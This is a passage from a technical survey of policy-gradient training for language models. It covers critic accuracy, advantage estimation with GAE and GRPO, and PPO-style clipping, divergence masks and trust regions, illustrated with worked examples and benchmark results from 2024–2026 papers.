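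Schulman and colleagues show that this holds generally. With λ = 1, the estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is, but it is noisy. A lower λ reduces the noise and adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. They consider bias more harmful than noise, because biased updates can lead an algorithm to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

With λ = 0.95 and the same faulty critic, A's advantage averages −0.13, close to the correct value, but only because the response has two tokens. In a long response, about 95% of the weight falls on the next 60 residuals, and a final score 100 tokens away counts for less than 1%. An early token's advantage then depends almost entirely on how the critic's predictions change over the next few sentences.

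Wen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback has typically used λ of about 0.95, while training on checkable answers uses values very close to 1. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, advise against low values for language models because of the bias, and set λ to exactly 1. A compromise from an earlier method, VAPO, adjusts λ to the length of the response:

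λ = 1 − 1 / (α × T),

where T is the number of tokens and α is a constant that the developer chooses. With α = 1.5, λ is about 0.9997 for 2,000 tokens. In a long response, this setting leaves the last residual with roughly half its weight by the time it reaches the first token.

The drawback of a λ near 1 is that the critic contributes much less to the estimate. It provides a baseline, the expected score to subtract from the actual one, but the actual score determines most of the credit. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models works this way, and that few researchers have tried using the critic's predictions in place of final scores.

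### How often critics get token credit wrong

In *VinePPO* (2024), Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues found good evidence for this caution by comparing PPO's critic with sampled continuations. At each step of a maths solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the true value. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters.

The critic's predictions were often badly wrong, and it rated some hopeless partial solutions as promising and vice versa. At first, few predictions fell within 0.05 of the true value, but by the end of training about 65% did. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic gave the best one the highest value little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors were larger at later steps in the solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can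 rely on memorization, while later steps vary more.

These critics had scored well on the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for. Their scores were between 0.7 and 0.9. But this measure pools text from all the prompts, so a critic can probably score well just by telling easy problems from hard ones. That ability helps with the baseline but doesn't help identify which step of a solution mattered.

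Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether better value estimates would produce a better policy by replacing PPO's critic with nine sampled continuations per step and changing nothing else. Each step's advantage was the change in the average score, shared by all its tokens. This method, VinePPO, reached higher accuracy than both PPO and GRPO on two sets of maths problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its training iterations took up to twice as long as PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, iterations took up to five times as long, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about one-third of the time. Since VinePPO and PPO differed only in their value estimates, this is strong evidence that more accurate credit helps. But sampling from every step of a 50,000-token response would take far more compute.

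In October 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *TPPO*, reported a similar failure in a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They had the policy write eight responses to each of 64 training prompts, and sampled 128 continuations from each of nine points along every response to estimate the chance of success. They then checked whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate between neighbouring points. The critic did no better than chance, getting the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

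One of their examples shows how large the critic's errors can be. When a solution went from a correct calculation to the false claim that x = 0 was the only answer, its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Sampling noise explains some of the disagreement, since two estimates from 128 continuations each can differ by several points by chance. It can't explain most of it, because in a separate test with the policy held fixed, a standard critic agreed with 50.70% of all nonzero changes and only 51.14% of those larger than one standard error. The marked points in that test were a tenth of a response apart, so it covers long passages and doesn't directly measure credit for single tokens.

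### Building values from changes in log-odds

Wang and colleagues' method, Tracking-Value PPO, has the critic predict changes in value and adds them up. It applies when the score is either 0 or 1, so that V(s) is the probability of success. The log-odds of a probability p are log( p / (1 − p) ), and Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of V(s·a) − log-odds of V(s) = log( P(a | s, success) / P(a | s, failure) ).

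A token raises the log-odds of success if it is more common in responses that go on to succeed than in those that fail. In the two-token example, if we treat the score of 0.5 after B as a 50% chance of success, 28.6% of successful responses start with A, compared with 61.5% of failed ones. The log of the ratio of the first percentage to the second is −0.77, which equals the change in log-odds when the chance of success falls from 0.35 to 0.2.

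At each position, the new critic outputs one number. The first is the starting log-odds, and each later one is a change in the log-odds. The software adds up the numbers so far and converts the total to a probability. Training fits each probability to the final outcome with cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Each change affects every prediction from that point on, so training adjusts it using their combined errors. The method needs no extra samples or labels. Bayes' rule describes the true values, but the network may not learn them.

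With the policy held fixed, a critic built this way predicted the direction correctly 52.71% of the time, compared with 50.70% for a standard critic that used the same loss. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The gains in task scores were much larger. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks and includes SPPO, the single-action version of PPO described earlier.

| Model | Responses per prompt | PPO | SPPO | GRPO | Tracking-Value PPO |
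|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 35.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4 | 37.3 | not tested | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0 | 55.4 | not tested | 64.1 |

A two-point gain in direction seems too small to explain a seven-to-ten-point gain in accuracy. But the gap between the critics widened when each trained alongside its own policy, reaching 3.9 to 6.8 points at the last four checkpoints. At those checkpoints, the new critic's advantages also had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often, judging by the sampled continuations.

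But the second figure may simply reflect the range of the new critic's predictions, which always lie between 0 and 1. The main experiments used λ = 1, where the advantage is the score minus the prediction, so the new critic's advantages are positive throughout a correct response and negative throughout a wrong one. A standard critic can predict 1.1 partway through a correct response, which makes the advantage negative. Keeping predictions in range would fix this without improving the credit for any particular token. In an ablation, a standard critic with bounded predictions beat ordinary PPO but stayed below Tracking-Value PPO. The new construction therefore seems to train better policies, but it is not clear that finer token credit is the main reason.

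The same rule can also assign credit without a critic. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compute each token's probability twice, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is taken as the change in the log-odds of success. If V is the current chance of success, a token's advantage is roughly V(1 − V) times this number, so tokens get the most credit when the outcome is uncertain. The method beat GRPO and two other baselines by up to 6.0 points on one maths competition set. However, the formula calls for the second probability to come from failed responses only, and OPPO takes it from all responses. According to Li and colleagues' analysis, this approximation is worst when V is near one half, where the method assigns the most credit.

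### Replacing the critic with a group average

GRPO avoids the problem of inaccurate critics by having none. The policy writes a group of G responses to the same prompt, and every token in response i gets the advantage

Advᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean of R₁ … R_G ) / ( standard deviation of R₁ … R_G ).

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

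The group's mean is an estimate of V at the prompt, so GRPO amounts to GAE with λ = 1 and the same baseline at every position. If the group is large and we skip the division, the result is the single-action credit from the two-token example.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Some researchers drop the division to remove this bias. Lambert points out that dropping it also reduces the weight on hard problems where only one or two attempts succeed, which may be the most useful. Without the division, GRPO is the same, apart from a constant factor, as RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others.

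GRPO's baseline is reliable because it comes from real scores, but the developer has to sample several responses per prompt and wait for the slowest to finish.

### Making the critic more accurate

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that the poor results come from how researchers trained their critics. Critics see few long, correct responses before training starts. Their newly added output layer also produces such large gradients that the usual limit on gradient size almost stops the rest of the network from learning.

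Their remedy, S3AC, first trains the critic on responses from policies of different strengths. These responses include more long and correct ones. S3AC also starts the output layer with very small weights and raises the gradient limit from 1 to 10. During reinforcement learning, the critic's learning rate is five times the policy's. The critic fits final scores directly, while the policy's advantages use VAPO's length-adjusted λ with α = 1.5.

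With a 35-billion-parameter model, S3AC averaged 80.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 76.4 for an up-to-date version of GRPO. That run also used the critic to choose prompts of medium difficulty, so better estimates of each token's contribution may account for only part of the gain. The comparison is cleaner for a 397-billion-parameter model trained without this selection, where S3AC scored 87.3 on five benchmarks and GRPO scored 85.1.

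The critic helped more when the policy wrote only one response per prompt. There is no group to average then, and the two critic-free methods used averages over the whole batch instead. With the 35-billion-parameter model, they peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined, while S3AC reached 80.9. Much of this benefit probably comes from having a baseline suited to each prompt. At 1.5 billion parameters the results were mixed, and one of the critic-free methods narrowly beat S3AC on one model.

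Another way to improve a critic is to give it information that the policy doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues give theirs a reference solution, or the other responses in the group along with their scores. This doesn't bias the update as long as λ = 1 and the extra information doesn't depend on the token being evaluated, so it can't include the rest of the same response. In their tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, the critic with extra information produced the best policy in all four settings. It helped most with Sudoku, where an ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid can still be completed correctly.

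### Trusting the critic where it has proved accurate

All these methods still need a final score for every response. Actor-Critic with Action Chunking, which Wen and colleagues published in September 2026, drops this requirement for some problems. It credits passages of up to 10,000 tokens, or chunks, and uses the critic's predictions in place of final scores once the critic has proved accurate on the problem in question. Each training step works as follows:

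1. The software takes a stored response, cuts it at a random point, and has the policy write 16 continuations from there.
2. If the critic is not yet ready for the problem, all 16 run to the end and a judge scores them. The gap between their average score and the critic's prediction at the cut is the critic's error on that problem.
3. If the critic is ready, each continuation stops after at most 10,000 tokens. The critic rates the text at that point from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Any response that has already ended gets its real score.
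4. A continuation's advantage is its rating or score minus the average of the 16, and every new token in it gets this advantage.
5. The critic trains to predict that average from the text before the cut.

The critic is ready for a problem when its average error over all the problems sampled in the last five steps is below 0.20, its last recorded error on that problem is below 0.18, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. For a quarter of the ready problems, the developers still run the continuations to the end to audit the critic. The policy and critic are the same network with different prompts, and the critic's prompt includes an earlier successful solution if there is one.

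Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. GRPO's score peaked at 18.50% and the new method's at 20.57%. The new method passed GRPO's peak with 2.5 times less decoding compute (the compute the policy uses to write text), because it took 90 training steps instead of 120 and produced less text per step. This figure excludes the critic, the judge and the training updates, so the total reduction could differ, although decoding compute tracked GPU hours fairly closely in the main run. When the researchers counted only the best of 16 attempts at each problem, both methods levelled off at about the same score.

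The ablations support trusting the critic selectively:

- When the researchers treated every problem as ready once the overall error was low enough, the score fell from 13.56% at step 30 to 13.10% at step 40. A comparable run with the per-problem test reached 15.33% at step 40, when only 18% of the sampled problems were ready.
- With 2,000-token chunks, the score kept pace until step 50, peaked at 16.62% and fell to 13.57% by step 120. This run also changed where the software could cut responses, so chunk length may not be the only cause.
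- Without audits, the score peaked at 18.66%, still slightly above GRPO's.
- GRPO with continuations from stored partial responses fell well behind the new method for the same decoding compute, so the use of stored text doesn't explain the gain.

Even on ready problems, the critic's predictions at the cut were off by 0.211 on average at step 80. The average over each group of 16 was off by only 0.065, but about a third of the groups had finished within 10,000 tokens and so contained only real scores. In groups that relied entirely on the critic, the error was 0.106. These errors are tolerable when a chunk can substantially change the chance of success, but they would be much larger than the effect of a typical single token.

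The method is good evidence for using critics but not for token-level credit, because up to 10,000 tokens share each advantage. It also has to revisit problems repeatedly to measure the critic's error, so it doesn't suit training that uses each problem once.

### Checking a critic

The most direct test of the critic is to sample continuations from the same partial response and compare their average score with the critic's prediction. The continuations must come from the current policy, because the true values depend on it. At a true value of 0.5, an average over 128 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.06. Detecting smaller changes in value takes more samples. The test takes a lot of compute, so it makes sense to run it on a few dozen prompts at occasional checkpoints.

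The results are more useful when broken down by position, because an overall average can hide a critic that is accurate at the start of a response and poor later on. Two other useful checks are whether the critic gets the direction of change between points right, which a useless critic does about half the time, and how well it ranks alternative next steps, where guessing would pick the best of five options one time in five.

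A test that takes less compute is to compare the critic's prediction for the prompt alone with the average score of fresh responses. Shen and colleagues did this for S3AC and found that the two rose together. A critic that fails this test can't even provide a good baseline, but passing is only weak evidence that it assigns credit correctly within a response, as with high explained variance, and for the same reason.

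Two further signs need no extra samples. If scores can only be 0 or 1, predictions outside that range are certainly wrong. And wherever the policy writes several responses per prompt, the group's average offers a benchmark that the critic should beat. Venkatraman and colleagues build this comparison into a method called TETHER, which uses the baseline

(1 − ρ) × average score of the other responses + ρ × critic's prediction,

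and chooses the ρ that best predicts the actual scores. If ρ stays close to 0, the critic is adding almost nothing to the group average, and the developer could remove it.

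## Building the clipped probability-ratio update

Once every token has an advantage, the training algorithm uses these advantages to update the model's weights. The simplest update rule is valid for only one step on each batch of responses. PPO's clipped ratio extends the rule to several steps on the same batch.

### The gradient on fresh samples

For a prompt x, the policy's expected score J is the sum of π(y | x) R(x, y) over all possible responses y. Training needs the gradient of J, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. Nobody can add up every possible response, but the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π turns the gradient into an average over responses that the policy itself writes:

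∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ].

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient splits into one term per token. With each token's advantage in place of the score, it becomes

∇J = E[ Σₜ Advₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the text before token yₜ. Subtracting V(sₜ) to get the advantage doesn't change the average. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so ∇ log π averages to zero over them, and any number that depends only on sₜ cancels. Shen and colleagues use the same fact to show that rewards received before a token can drop out of its term.

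### Why a second step needs a correction

Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so developers want more than one update from each batch. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common. But the formula above averages over responses from the current policy, and after the first step, the batch comes from an older policy.

In the two-token example, suppose the first step raises the probability of D after A from 0.20 to 0.26. Fresh responses that start with A would now contain D 26% of the time, but the old batch contains it only 20% of the time. Let a single adjustable number θ be the log-odds of D against C. The expected score after A equals the probability of D, so its true slope in θ is 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192. The log-probabilities of D and C have slopes of 0.74 and −0.26, and their recorded advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. The old batch therefore gives

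0.20 × 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.80 × (−0.2) × (−0.26) = 0.160,

which is about 17% too small.

The remedy is to count each token according to how much more or less likely it has become. Each D counts 0.26 / 0.20 = 1.3 times and each C counts 0.74 / 0.80 = 0.925 times, which brings the estimate back to 0.192. This weight is the importance ratio,

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ),

where μ is the behaviour policy that wrote the batch. The correction works only if μ gave some probability to every token that the new policy might write, since no weight can make up for a token that never appears.

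The quantity that training now maximises is

L(π) = E[ Σₜ ρₜ Advₜ ],

with the average taken over responses from μ. Researchers call L a surrogate objective because it stands in for the expected score. Its gradient for one token is Advₜ × ρₜ × ∇ log π(yₜ | sₜ). When the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and this is the ordinary policy gradient.

Shen and colleagues describe the resulting training loop:

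1. Freeze a copy of the policy as μ, have it write a batch of responses, and record the log-probability of every token.
2. Compute the advantages once and keep them fixed.
3. For each update, compute the current log-probabilities, subtract the recorded ones and exponentiate to get the ratios. Then take a gradient step.
4. After the planned number of updates, discard the batch and start again.

Holding the advantages fixed in step 2 introduces an error that the ratio doesn't remove. When D becomes more likely, the value of A rises from 0.20 to 0.26, but A's recorded advantage is still based on the old 20% chance of D. The recorded advantages become less reliable as the policy changes.

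### PPO's minimum and clip

The surrogate also has no natural stopping point. If a token's advantage is positive, a higher ratio always increases the objective, and an algorithm could keep pushing until the policy no longer resembles the one that produced the data. Trust region policy optimisation, PPO's predecessor, set an explicit limit on the KL divergence between the two policies, but enforcing that limit is expensive for large networks. PPO instead changes each token's term to

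min( ρₜ Advₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Advₜ ),

where clip(…) moves any ratio outside the interval to its nearest end. With ε = 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside it the two expressions are equal and the token gets the normal update. Outside it there are four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Term that PPO uses | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above 1.2 | 1.2 × advantage | No gradient |
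| Positive | Below 0.8 | Ratio × advantage | Probability rises |
| Negative | Above 1.2 | Ratio × advantage | Probability falls |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | 0.8 × advantage | No gradient |

Token D, with an advantage of 0.8 and a ratio of 1.3, falls in the first row. The unclipped expression is 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04 and the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the minimum is 0.96. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero and D contributes nothing to the update.

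If the token's advantage were −0.15 at the same ratio, the unclipped and clipped expressions would be −0.195 and −0.18. The minimum is −0.195, which still depends on the ratio, so the gradient is nonzero and the update lowers the token's probability. Because all tokens share the same weights, an update for one token can raise the probability of another token with a negative advantage. Taking the minimum lets PPO reverse that increase.

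PPO therefore ignores a token only if its ratio is outside the interval and its advantage would push the ratio further out. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions a proximity criterion and a direction criterion. The clipped update is the same as multiplying each token's unclipped surrogate gradient by a mask that is 0 if both conditions hold and 1 otherwise.

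A token's ratio can still leave the interval, because clipping only stops that token's own term in the objective from pushing the ratio further, and updates for other tokens can move it too. Clipping has no effect on the first update of a batch, when every ratio is 1.

The way developers average the token terms also affects the update. GRPO commonly divides each response's total by its length, so the penalty on each token in a wrong 2,000-token answer gets a tenth of the weight it would get in an equally wrong 200-token answer. Lambert notes that this division comes from common implementations and isn't part of the formal derivation. Dividing by the number of tokens in the whole batch instead gives long responses more total influence.

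### What the surrogate leaves out

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact expression for the surrogate's error when responses have a finite length and γ = 1. Let T be the maximum length. The true change in expected score is

J(π) − J(μ) = L′(π) − Δ,

where, averaging over responses from μ,

L′(π) = E[ R Σₜ (ρₜ − 1) ],

Δ = E[ R Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ × … × ρ_T) ].

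When the two policies are equal, L′ has, on average, the same gradient as the version above with exact advantages. The proof rewrites the change in a response's probability as a sum of single-token changes. In the term for token t, earlier tokens keep their old probabilities and later tokens take their new probabilities. The surrogate drops the correction for the later tokens and treats each change as if the old policy would still finish the response. The error term Δ therefore contains the interactions between changes at different positions.

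Suppose the new policy in the two-token example writes A with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, and D after A with probability 0.26 instead of 0.20. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.060 in the expected score, but the true gain is only 0.054. The surrogate is too high because it weights the increase in D's probability by the old probability of A, 0.5, instead of the new one, 0.4.

Longer responses contain more pairs of positions whose changes can interact, about two million pairs for 2,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues bound the error using total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has moved from some next tokens to others. Let ξ be the largest possible absolute score, D_max the largest total variation distance at any partial text, and D_sum the expected sum of these distances along a response. Then both of these hold:

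J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 2ξT(T − 1) D_max²

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L′(π) − 4ξ D_sum

If the surrogate gain exceeds either penalty, the new policy is certain to be better. The first penalty grows with the square of the length, while the second grows only linearly if the typical change per token stays the same.

These guarantees are too weak to use directly for real responses. With scores between 0 and 1, 2,000 tokens and a D_max of 0.01, the first penalty is about 800, although the score can't change by more than 1. The penalty falls below 1 only if no next-token distribution moves more than about 0.035% of its probability. The second bound requires the average movement per token to stay below about 0.0125%. The theory is a good reason to keep the two policies close, but it doesn't show that an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is safe.

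The bound also suggests that early changes are riskier, because more tokens follow them. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a change's weight in the bound is proportional to the number of tokens still to come. In a 2,000-token response, a change at token 100 has 19 times the weight of the same change at token 1,900. The bound describes the worst case, though, so this doesn't establish that early changes are usually 19 times as risky. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits early in the response. It also tracks the weighted average of changes so far and tightens the limit when earlier changes were large. They report the best average scores among the methods they compared on three years of AIME, an American maths competition, across several model sizes.

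### Rare tokens and common tokens

The total variation distance between the old and new policies at a given partial text is half the average of |ρ − 1| over next tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO's clip checks |ρ − 1| only for the token the old policy actually wrote, so it tests a noisy estimate of the distance based on one sample. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) interprets the clip the same way.

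The sample is especially misleading when a model chooses from 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely. Qi and colleagues give the example of a rare token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO blocks any further increase, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.808 and stays inside the interval, although 19% of the probability has moved. The KL divergence is also larger for the common token, at about 0.18 compared with 0.009 for the rare one, if we treat all other tokens as one group.

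Earlier methods had already addressed the rare-token half of this problem. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, raises only the upper limit. Qi and colleagues ran it with an interval of 0.8 to 1.28. This lets the probabilities of promising tokens rise further before clipping, but for rare tokens the difference is very small in absolute terms. A token with probability 0.0001 can rise to 0.000128 instead of 0.00012.

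CISPO, from the 2025 report on the MiniMax-M1 model, keeps the gradient for every token and weights it by the capped probability ratio. At a ratio of 1.3, PPO gives token D no gradient, while CISPO with a cap of 5 multiplies the gradient of D's log-probability by 1.3 × 0.8, the ratio times the advantage. Rare but useful tokens can therefore keep becoming more likely. But nothing stops a token's probability from moving further from its old value, and Qi and colleagues criticise CISPO for abandoning the trust region altogether.

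*BandPO* (2026) still clips the ratio but adjusts the interval to the token's probability. The interval contains the ratios that satisfy a limit on divergence, so it can be wider for rare tokens than for common ones.

### Masking by divergence

Divergence PPO, or DPPO, is Qi and colleagues' own solution. It keeps PPO's direction test and replaces the proximity test with a measure of how far the next-token distribution has moved. A token loses its gradient in two situations:

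- Its advantage is positive, its ratio is above 1, and the divergence exceeds a threshold δ.
- Its advantage is negative, its ratio is below 1, and the divergence exceeds δ.

Comparing the full distributions would take too much memory, so the simplest version compares only the sampled token's probabilities, using |μ(yₜ | sₜ) − π(yₜ | sₜ)|. These are the same two probabilities used in the ratio. A more detailed version compares the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens and groups the rest together, but it performed about the same.

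The table uses the simple version with a threshold of 0.15 and covers the case where the advantage pushes each token's probability further in the direction it has already moved.

| Change in probability | Ratio | PPO, interval 0.8 to 1.2 | Difference | DPPO, threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | Blocked | 0.0099 | Allowed |
| 0.20 to 0.26 | 1.3 | Blocked | 0.06 | Allowed |
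| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | Allowed | 0.19 | Blocked |

Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy on them. DPPO came close, but CISPO and an uncapped version with no mask both collapsed, despite the low learning rates typical of language model training. CISPO collapsed earlier, perhaps because its cap mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens.

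A much weaker mask was enough to prevent the collapse. It blocked only tokens that had a negative advantage and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which accounted for no more than 0.5% of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was not enough to stabilise the run. This is good evidence that the damage came from pushing down tokens that had been likely under the model, a kind of change that a ratio test is slow to detect.

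Another experiment supports the part of the objection about rare tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster when the researchers removed both clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. Removing only one limit worked less well. Removing the upper limit, an extreme form of DAPO's change, helped little. Removing the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its token choices are, then collapsed. DAPO's diagnosis therefore seems right, but raising the upper limit addresses only part of the problem.

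In five larger experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's limits and reached higher AIME scores. The baselines were often unstable, and some collapsed. DPPO also improved a learned reward faster than GRPO did on open-ended conversation tasks. These are strong results for the mask. However, small numerical differences between the generating and training software caused part of the instability, so the gap might be narrower in a system without those differences.

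DPPO's direction test still relies on one token's ratio, and Zhou and colleagues show that it can be wrong. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under the old policy and now have 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The third token has risen, so DPPO would treat a positive advantage for it as a push outward. But raising it further takes most of the probability from the first token, which had risen too much, and so brings the whole distribution closer to the old one. Their formula for the direction of change in the KL divergence is

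(π_k − μ_k) + Σᵢ πᵢ (μᵢ − πᵢ),

where k is the sampled token. A positive result means that raising token k increases the divergence. In this example the terms are 0.05 and −0.14, so the divergence falls. The ratio test uses only the sign of the first term. In their experiments, the full formula predicted the actual change more reliably and improved training. It is only a prediction, because each update combines the gradients of all the tokens in a batch.

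### The ratio's two jobs

In PPO's gradient, the ratio scales each token's update to correct for old data and also determines whether the token contributes at all. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, November 2026) separated these two effects by removing one at a time. One version set the scaling factor to 1, which removed the correction, but kept the clipping test. The other kept the scaling but removed the clipping, so every token contributed.

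In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on Countdown, a task that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch was used for two updates. GRPO stayed stable without the correction and learned only slightly less well, but it became unstable without clipping. Removing the correction was also harmless in DAPO and in GSPO, a variant that uses one ratio per response.

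Clipping probably explains why the correction mattered so little. If most ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2, setting them all to 1 changes most tokens' weights by no more than about 20%. In the earlier calculation with token D, leaving out the correction shrank the gradient from 0.192 to 0.160 but didn't change its direction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected gradient is biased but argue that the bias does little harm when the data are nearly fresh.

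Clipping wasn't always necessary either. Dr. GRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. After 300 steps, the full version reached a reward of 0.74, compared with 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang and colleagues attribute these small differences to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 with the division and 0.875 without it. Their explanation is plausible, but they leave open whether the unclipped version would stay stable in a longer run.

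### When each batch serves for one update

Using each batch for only one gradient update makes the correction unnecessary, but it also means that clipping has no effect. The current and old policies are identical when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is 1 and no token leaves the interval. In this setting, GRPO improved on Countdown at first, then collapsed within 800 steps as the policy moved far from the reference model. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model also degraded sharply late in training. With a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001, training on Countdown still collapsed, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

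Fresh data therefore don't guarantee stable training. The cause of the instability is less certain, because the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the training software even with identical weights, so the data may not have been perfectly fresh.

Zhang and colleagues propose a trust region that needs no old probabilities. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), averages the current log-probabilities of a response's tokens and ignores the whole response if the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The reasoning is that if a token's probability p changes by a small amount d, the KL divergence changes by at least about

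d² / ( 2p(1 − p) ).

Changing a response's probability p by 0.01 produces a KL divergence between the old and new policies of 0.0002 at p = 0.5, but about 0.0026 at p = 0.98. Updates to a response that the model already considers very likely can therefore have an unusually large effect on the policy.

LGPO stayed stable even when each batch was used for one update. On Countdown, it ignored 24.7% of tokens, nearly half of which had zero advantage and would not have contributed to training. When the researchers randomly discarded responses at the same rate, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they ignored likely responses with positive advantages but kept those with negative advantages. These results, like the DPPO experiments, suggest that penalizing tokens to which the model assigned high probability is a major source of instability.

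LGPO matched GRPO's accuracy in training with several updates per batch. Across four maths benchmarks, LGPO averaged 26.0 against GRPO's 25.5 with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 against 33.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. These differences are too small to show that LGPO produces better policies.

LGPO also cut the time for one pass through the training problems by about 15%, from 3.37 hours to 2.85. It saves this time by not running the model again to recompute the old probabilities with the training software. A system that already reuses the probabilities recorded during generation would gain less.

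These results weaken the claim that PPO-style training needs known data probabilities, at least for nearly fresh data from the model itself. The experiments covered only models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, and the main runs used at most four updates per batch. In additional Countdown runs with 8 and 16 updates, LGPO finished at 0.76 both times, while GRPO finished at 0.72 with 8 updates and 0.66 with 16. But Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to deteriorate as the data get older, because the missing correction would matter more.

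### What open training reports use

DeepSeek used GRPO for its V3 and R1 models, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter maths model trained with both DPPO's mask, at a threshold of 0.15, and a CISPO-style cap of 5 on the importance weight. The first two of its three reinforcement learning runs used group-average advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, and the third used a critic.

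Their learning rate was 10 to 20 times the common value of 0.000001, and they used each batch for an average of 19 updates in the first run, 9 in the second and 7 in the third. The first run raised the model's AIME 2026 score from 83.54% to 87.50%. The mask evidently allowed much more reuse than usual, but the reward still eventually collapsed in both of the first two runs if training continued. Prignano and colleagues attribute the collapse to the growing distance between the current and behaviour policies. They kept earlier checkpoints, from updates 213 and 179.

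### Signs of a failing update

Many training systems log the clip fraction, the share of tokens whose gradient the clip removes. A low clip fraction does not show that a run is stable. In the GRPO runs that used each batch once, it was necessarily zero, yet the KL divergence from the reference model climbed and the reward collapsed. As with bad token rewards, the warning sign was a rising KL together with a falling reward.

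The updates that matter most can also be easy to miss when the clip fraction is small. In the DPPO stability test, the harmful updates never exceeded 0.5% of the total, but the reward became more erratic as their share grew. Logging a separate count of tokens with negative advantages that have lost a large amount of probability, such as 0.5, would help catch these updates, because they barely affect an average over all tokens.

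Entropy can rise or fall when training goes wrong. It collapsed when Qi and colleagues removed only the lower limit for rare tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with 16 updates per batch, clipping alone ended with an entropy of 2.21 and a reward of 0.66, while LGPO ended with an entropy of 0.80 and a reward of 0.76. A sharp change in entropy together with a stalled reward is a better warning than either alone.

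The clip fraction is most informative when the developer plots it separately for each update within a batch. On the first update, every ratio should be exactly 1 and the clip fraction should be zero, so any clipping means that the two probabilities in the ratio came from different weights or different software. The clip fraction should then rise as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data.

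## Obtaining the probabilities that the ratio needs

The denominator of the importance ratio is the propensity, the probability that the behaviour policy gave to the recorded text. This probability may be out of date, come from software that rounds differently, or not exist. Even with an exact propensity, the developer must decide whether the ratio covers one token, the text so far or the whole response.

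### Tokens, prefixes and whole responses

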